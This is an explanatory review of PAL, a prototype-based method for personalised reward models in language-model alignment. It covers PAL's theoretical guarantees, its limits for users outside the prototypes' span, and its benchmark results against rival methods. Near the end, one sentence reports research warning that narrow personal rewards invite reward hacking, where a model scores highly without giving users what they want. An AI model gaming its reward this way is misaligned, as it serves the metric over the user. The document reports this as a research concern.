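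In the length example, suppose a user starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5), which give an ideal point of 5. The model predicts that they will choose the summary at 4, but they choose the one at 9. Their choice fits any ideal point above 6.5, the midpoint between the two summaries. The algorithm can move the ideal point up by raising the user's second weight, or it can move a prototype or change f. Changing the weight affects only this user's predictions, while the other changes affect everyone's, so training keeps those only if they also fit the other users' answers.

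The prototypes need not be close to any real user. Users at 2 and 7 fit prototypes at 0 and 10, but they fit prototypes at −10 and 20 equally well, with weights of (0.6, 0.4) for the first user and about (0.43, 0.57) for the second. Good predictions are therefore not enough reason to treat a prototype as the typical member of a social group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend resampling the data to check whether such components stay the same, and asking people whether any labels attached to them make sense.

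Developers choose the number of prototypes, K, by cross-validation. They train models with different values of K and keep the value that gives the best predictions on held-out comparisons. If K is too small, the model groups together people who disagree, while too large a K means it has to learn more weights for each user.

To place a new user, PAL freezes f and the prototypes and learns only the K weights. Because the weights add up to one, only K − 1 are unknown. With two prototypes, there is one unknown, and consistent answers narrow it quickly. A new user who prefers the summary at 9 to the one at 4 has an ideal point above 6.5. If they then prefer a summary at 5 to one at 10, their ideal point is below 7.5, so their second weight is between 0.65 and 0.75. Before a new user has answered anything, PAL can use the average of the seen users' weights as a first guess.

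A developer can then use the personal reward in RLHF. The developer can also leave the language model as it is, generate several responses and show the user the one with the highest score, which avoids training a separate language model for every user.

### How many answers each person must give

Chen and colleagues analysed PAL-A with a linear f and, for simplicity, joined the prompt and response into one list of D numbers. The change of variables from the earlier work on metrics then applies, with one metric M and a vector v for each user. In PAL, v = Qw, where Q is a D-by-K table shared by all users, so each user adds about K unknowns instead of D (for example, 5 instead of 768).

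PAL avoids the impossibility result of Wang, So and Vinayak for D or fewer comparisons per user because it restricts every user's v to the same K-column table. Their proof requires each user's v to be unrestricted.

Theorem 1 concerns new pairs judged by seen users. If N users each answer m random comparisons, then with high probability the prediction loss exceeds that of the best possible K-prototype model by at most about

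√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a fixed excess loss, the number of answers per user must therefore grow in proportion to D²/N + KD/N + K. The first two terms are the shared cost of learning the metric and prototypes, which falls as more users join. The last is the cost of learning one's own weights. The corresponding bound for separate ideal points is D²/N + D. The next table compares the two for D = 768 and K = 5. Because the constants are missing, its numbers are relative costs and not actual numbers of questions.

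| Seen users | Separate ideal points | PAL with 5 prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,358 | 599 |
| 10,000 | 827 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 774 | 11 |
| 589,824 | 769 | 6 |

The last row has D² users, the number at which Chen and colleagues simplify their formula for the data needed per user to about K. Fewer users are enough under the full formula, since about D²/K of them, or 118,000 here, already bring the shared part of that requirement down to K. But D covers the prompt and response together, so if each has 768 numbers, D is 1,536 and D² is about 2.4 million.

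Theorem 2 concerns people who were not in the training data. After a new user has answered m comparisons, the excess loss, averaged over new users, is at most about

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

The first term measures how well the shared parts of the model carry over to new people. It shrinks only when the model is trained on more users, so extra answers from a newcomer cannot reduce it. The second term implies that a newcomer needs to answer only about K questions.

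At realistic sizes, that first term makes the bound too large to be useful. The theorem measures loss on a scale from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing. With D = 768, K = 5 and 589,824 seen users, the first term is about 1.02 before multiplying by the constants. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 61 million seen users. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, so PAL may still work with fewer users, but evidence that it can place people from a few answers has to come from experiments.

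The theorems also apply only to PAL-A with a linear f, not to PAL-B, the version the authors recommend. They assume that the two items in a comparison are independent random points on a sphere, but in a real comparison both responses answer the same prompt, so half of the joined list is identical for the two items. In the linear model, the prompt therefore cancels out of the personal term, so a user's departure from the shared taste cannot depend on what they asked.

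Both theorems also measure loss relative to the best model with K prototypes. If people's preferences are not close to a blend of K prototypes, the excess loss can be tiny even when the predictions are poor. Theorem 2 also assumes that new users come from the same population as the seen users.

### People outside the blend

Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the model can only place a user's ideal point in the region between the prototypes, called their convex hull. If the prototypes are at 0 and 10, the model places a user whose true ideal is 14 at 10. That user prefers a summary at 16 to one at 11, but the model predicts the opposite, however many more answers they give. With more features, a user can also fall outside the hull by caring about something on which the prototypes don't differ. If the prototypes differ only in length, for example, no blend of them can represent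 a preference for formal language.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed PAL model will not generalise to such users. They suggest learning prototypes continually as new people arrive but leave this to future work.

A later paper from the group, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025), studies a problem with the same structure. Tasks arrive one after another and share a representation of the data, but each has its own small prediction layer. In PAL's terms, a task would be a user, the representation would be f and the prototypes, and the layer would be the user's weights. For each new task, the algorithm freezes the representation, fits a new layer to a small sample and checks the error. If the error is low enough, it moves on to the next task. Otherwise it collects more data and relearns the representation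 from this task and the earlier ones that failed the check.

Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm relearns its representation a bounded number of times, no matter how many tasks arrive. In an experiment with 50 image classification tasks based on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it did so 8 times on average. If people's preferences behaved like these tasks, a developer would only occasionally need to revise the prototypes.

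However, the check requires knowing the lowest error that any model could achieve on the task. For a PAL user, that means knowing how inconsistent their answers are. If the model predicts 70% of a newcomer's choices correctly, the newcomer may be answering erratically or may have a clear preference that the prototypes miss. Wang and colleagues studied this ambiguity in a related linear problem with d features. They proved that without knowing the noise level, no test can reliably determine whether a given representation is adequate from fewer than some multiple of √d examples. Asking some questions twice would give a rough estimate of a person's consistency, provided they didn't remember their first answers.

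Wang and colleagues did not test their algorithm on preference data or discuss PAL. The algorithm also needs the most examples from the tasks that fit worst. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each check used 800 training images from each of two classes, and each time a check failed, the algorithm relearned using another 4,900 per class. An image collection can supply that many examples, but a person with unusual tastes is unlikely to answer thousands of questions.

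## How PAL has performed in tests, 2024 to 2026

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL on simulated users, whose preferences they set. In one simulation, 100 users belonged to three groups, each with its own ideal point, and each user made 100 choices. PAL correctly predicted 72% of new choices with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three, the actual number of groups. But adding prototypes could lower accuracy when users had made few choices. In simulations with five prototypes, PAL needed about 40 answers from a new user to predict their choices about as well as those of users in its training data.

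In another test, each artificial user had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed or disagreed with statements from Anthropic's Persona dataset. PAL's accuracy for users seen in training approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the number of interests. The test used a lot of data, with 10,000 users per interest and up to 1,000 answers from each.

### Reddit summaries relabelled by length

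The main language test used a public collection of Reddit posts, each with two machine-written summaries and a worker's choice between them. Chen and colleagues discarded the choices and instead assigned each worker a preference for longer or shorter summaries. The seen users were the ten most active workers, a majority of whom were assigned to prefer longer summaries. The unseen users were 31 other workers, 70% of whom were randomly assigned to prefer longer summaries.

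The researchers compared PAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with P-DPO, a personalised version. The "Large" versions of PAL retrain a small language model along with the networks on top of it, while the "Tiny" versions leave the language model unchanged. PAL used two prototypes and was given ten answers from each unseen user.

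| Model | Trained parameters | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B-Large | 352 million | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A-Large | 352 million | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 2.4 million | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 1.6 million | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, individual | 6.7 billion | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 6.7 billion | 58.9% | 55.4% |

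For seen users, PAL-B-Large beat P-DPO by 1.7 percentage points with about one nineteenth of the parameters. Its lead of roughly 36 points for unseen users is less informative, because P-DPO treats all new users alike. That gap mostly shows the benefit of collecting any preferences from new users. It was also unusually easy to tell which group a new user belonged to, because the labels follow length and a single choice between a long and a short summary is enough.

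Always picking the longer summary would score about 70% on the unseen users if each contributed the same number of test pairs. DPO and P-DPO score well below that, and PAL-A-Large barely exceeds it. Giving PAL-A-Large 100 answers per new user instead of ten raised its score only to 74.4%, so a shortage of answers was not the problem. PAL-B-Large achieved the strong result for new users, but the group's theorems cover PAL-A.

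On the workers' own choices, by contrast, extra prototypes made almost no difference. In an earlier experiment, a small version of PAL-A scored 59.3% for seen users with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

### Images and the lack of disagreement

Pick-a-Pic is a collection of more than 500,000 choices between two AI-generated images. Its creators' reward model, PickScore, is a retrained version of CLIP-H, an image-and-text model with 986 million parameters. PAL-B-Tiny leaves CLIP-H unchanged and trains 6.3 million parameters on top of it. On the first version of the test set, PickScore scored 71.9% and PAL 71.1%. The second version has 7,804 pairs that did not overlap with PickScore's training data. On those pairs, PAL scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0% when both were trained on the same data. PAL reached 70.5% when trained on newer data.

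Chen and colleagues set K to 1 for this test, so every user shared one reward. The result is evidence that a small network on top of a good image model can replace compute-intensive retraining, but the test did not examine whether PAL can learn different tastes.

Chen and colleagues chose a single prototype because they doubted that the data contained different tastes. Dataset collectors gave workers strict rubrics, and a few workers supplied much of the data. Chen and colleagues argue that workers given a strict rubric apply its criteria instead of expressing their own preferences. In the Pick-a-Pic training set, users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 image pairs that more than one of them had labelled, or 5.6%. If two users labelled each pair, one fixed choice per pair could match about 97% of the labels, which leaves little for personalisation to add. For the Reddit dataset, the researchers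 also kept only workers who agreed with them often enough.

To create disagreement, Chen and colleagues made a dataset called Pick-a-Filter. They divided 234 Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups and assigned one a preference for blue tones and the other a preference for red. For each pair they altered, they tinted either the chosen image in the group's favourite colour or the rejected image in the other colour. When they altered every pair, PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. The test included only users who were in the training data, and knowing a user's group was enough to answer every question from colour alone. The result shows that PAL can find a strong, simple division between people.

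### Comparisons by other groups

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared PAL with PReF, a method it introduced that represents a user's reward as a weighted sum of learned base rewards. PReF's weights, unlike PAL's, can be negative. A language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as liking long or short replies. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. The paper describes these figures in one place as a measure of how well the model ranks responses and in another as win rates over unpersonalised replies, but 50% means no benefit in either case.

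Each method got the same number of tuning runs. PReF selects the most informative questions to ask, which may explain part of its lead. In a separate test, it did as well with 15 selected questions as with more than 40 random ones. PAL's restriction to non-negative weights is a less likely cause, because if each of the seven pairs of traits is one dimension, eight well-placed prototypes are enough to surround all 84 users. That is only one more than the seven base rewards PReF would need.

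A month later, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) showed that PAL-B is a special case of its model. Both models give each user weights over several basis rewards, but a basis reward in LoRe can be any function of the prompt and response together, whereas in PAL-B it is the inner product of a function of the prompt and a function of the response. Bose and colleagues ran PAL's networks on fixed embeddings from an existing reward model, a setup similar to the Tiny versions of PAL, which did much worse than the Large ones in the Reddit test.

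The tests used three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users whose true rewards are weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which matches LoRe's assumptions. For Reddit, the tests used real choices from 40 workers. PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, but its users supplied only about four training comparisons each.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, retrained eight personalised methods or variants on small language models. Their Reddit data is almost certainly the version relabelled by length, because its ten training users had an average of 2,097 comparisons each, which matches the total of 20,969 training comparisons in the data that Chen and colleagues used. They also built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, which treats the title an author wrote for a research abstract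 as preferred and the title of a similar abstract by someone else as rejected.

The next table gives accuracy on new users. For PersonalLLM, it shows the setting with the most diverse users.

| Tested by | Data | Comparisons per seen user | Single reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM | 45 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit, real choices | 100 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
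| Bose and colleagues | Reddit, real choices | 150 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Rezk and colleagues | Reddit, by length | 2,097 | 73.7% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| Rezk and colleagues | PRISM | about 22 | 77.9% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Rezk and colleagues | Pref-LaMP | about 49 | 85.0% | 53.8% | 65.6% |

PAL was the most accurate reward model that Rezk and colleagues tested on Reddit. On PRISM, every personalised method was less accurate than a single reward for everyone, and the best of them, PReF, scored 74.3%. Rezk and colleagues ran LoRe's released code but could not reproduce its reported gain over a single reward.

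### Why the results conflict

Much of PAL's success on the Reddit data comes from relabelling the choices by length. It scored 87% to 92% for new users when length decided every choice, but about 64% or 65% when Bose and colleagues used the workers' real choices. On the real choices, PAL beat a single reward for all users by 4.9 points with 100 comparisons per seen user, but had no lead with 150. The workers may have differed too little for personalisation to help much, because the organisers had selected them for agreement.

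Weak disagreement may also matter on PRISM, even though its participants are diverse. A single reward predicted 78% of choices in the test by Rezk and colleagues, so people's choices had much in common. But PRISM's users did not judge the same prompts, so nobody can count how often two users disagreed about the same pair of replies. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs several users' judgements of each pair, so they had to add artificial annotations to PRISM.

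General reward models leave more room for improvement on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific judgements. The best of them, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse in all three domains than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The paper concludes that personal preferences call for specialised training.

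PAL did poorly on simulated users even though the experimenters had built in differences between them, so weak disagreement cannot explain those results. Scarce data is a better explanation for some of them. On PRISM with four comparisons per person, PAL beat a single reward model for users seen in training, by 70.8% to 64.0%, but lost to it for new users. This suggests that PAL overfit, learning details of the people in its training data that did not carry over to others. PAL's own simulations had already shown that extra prototypes can hurt performance when each person provides few comparisons.

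On PersonalLLM, LoRe improved on a single reward by about seven points, while PAL gained almost nothing from the same answers, so a lack of data does not fully explain PAL's result. Bose and colleagues also found that PAL's representations of new users hardly changed as those users answered more questions. This may be due to how the experimenters fitted the user weights rather than what the answers reveal.

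Implementation changes can greatly affect scores. A single reward scored 61.0% for new PRISM users in one paper and 77.9% in the other, a larger difference than between most methods within either paper. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues raised LoRe from 65.6% to 85.0% just by alternating between updating the basis rewards and the user weights. PAL's 53.8% on that dataset also looks like a training failure. PAL can reproduce a single reward by making all its prototypes identical, so it should be able to come close to 85% with a comparable language model.

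Given these explanations, the Reddit score is good evidence that PAL can detect a sharp division between users, but weak evidence that it can detect ordinary differences in taste. The PRISM scores are a reason to prefer a single reward model for everyone when each person has answered only a few questions, but they do not show how well a carefully tuned PAL would do with more answers from each person.

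### From accurate rewards to better text

All these accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts choices between finished responses. A developer also needs to know whether using the reward will produce text that the user likes better. Rezk and colleagues studied this for reward-guided decoding, in which a language model proposes likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and the system picks the one with the highest value of

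log-probability under the language model + λ × personal reward

The number λ controls how strongly the reward influences the text. Here the reward must be computed on unfinished sentences, which is a different task from ranking finished ones.

Rezk and colleagues checked how often this combined score was higher for the response a user chose than for the one they rejected. Reward models that ranked finished responses well were only slightly more likely to do well on this test. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These estimates are based on only a handful of methods and exclude PAL, which did not support this kind of decoding. Choosing the best of several complete responses, as PAL's designers suggest, is closer to what accuracy measures, but Rezk and colleagues consider it too slow for personalised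 text.

A language model optimised for a personal reward can also learn to score highly without giving the user what they want. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that rewards learned from a few narrow judgements are especially open to this problem, known as reward hacking. Still, a personal reward can help real people. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 15 choices each, then used PReF to personalise GPT-4o's replies. In 15 more choices, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

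Rezk and colleagues ran a test that did not depend on reward model scores. They generated titles for the abstracts in Pref-LaMP and measured their word overlap with the authors' own titles. They also tried a simpler method, retrieving examples of the author's earlier work and adding them to the prompt. The columns on the right give the overlap score for language models of four sizes, in billions of parameters.

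| Method | Reward accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or examples | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Single reward | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in reward accuracy made no visible difference to the titles. Both rewards helped a little at every model size, but retrieved examples helped more from 3 billion parameters upwards, probably because larger models pick up patterns from examples better. Matching an author's title is a narrow test because it measures how someone writes, not which replies they like to read. Still, the result gives developers a reason to try retrieval before building a personal reward model for tasks where a user's own writing is available.
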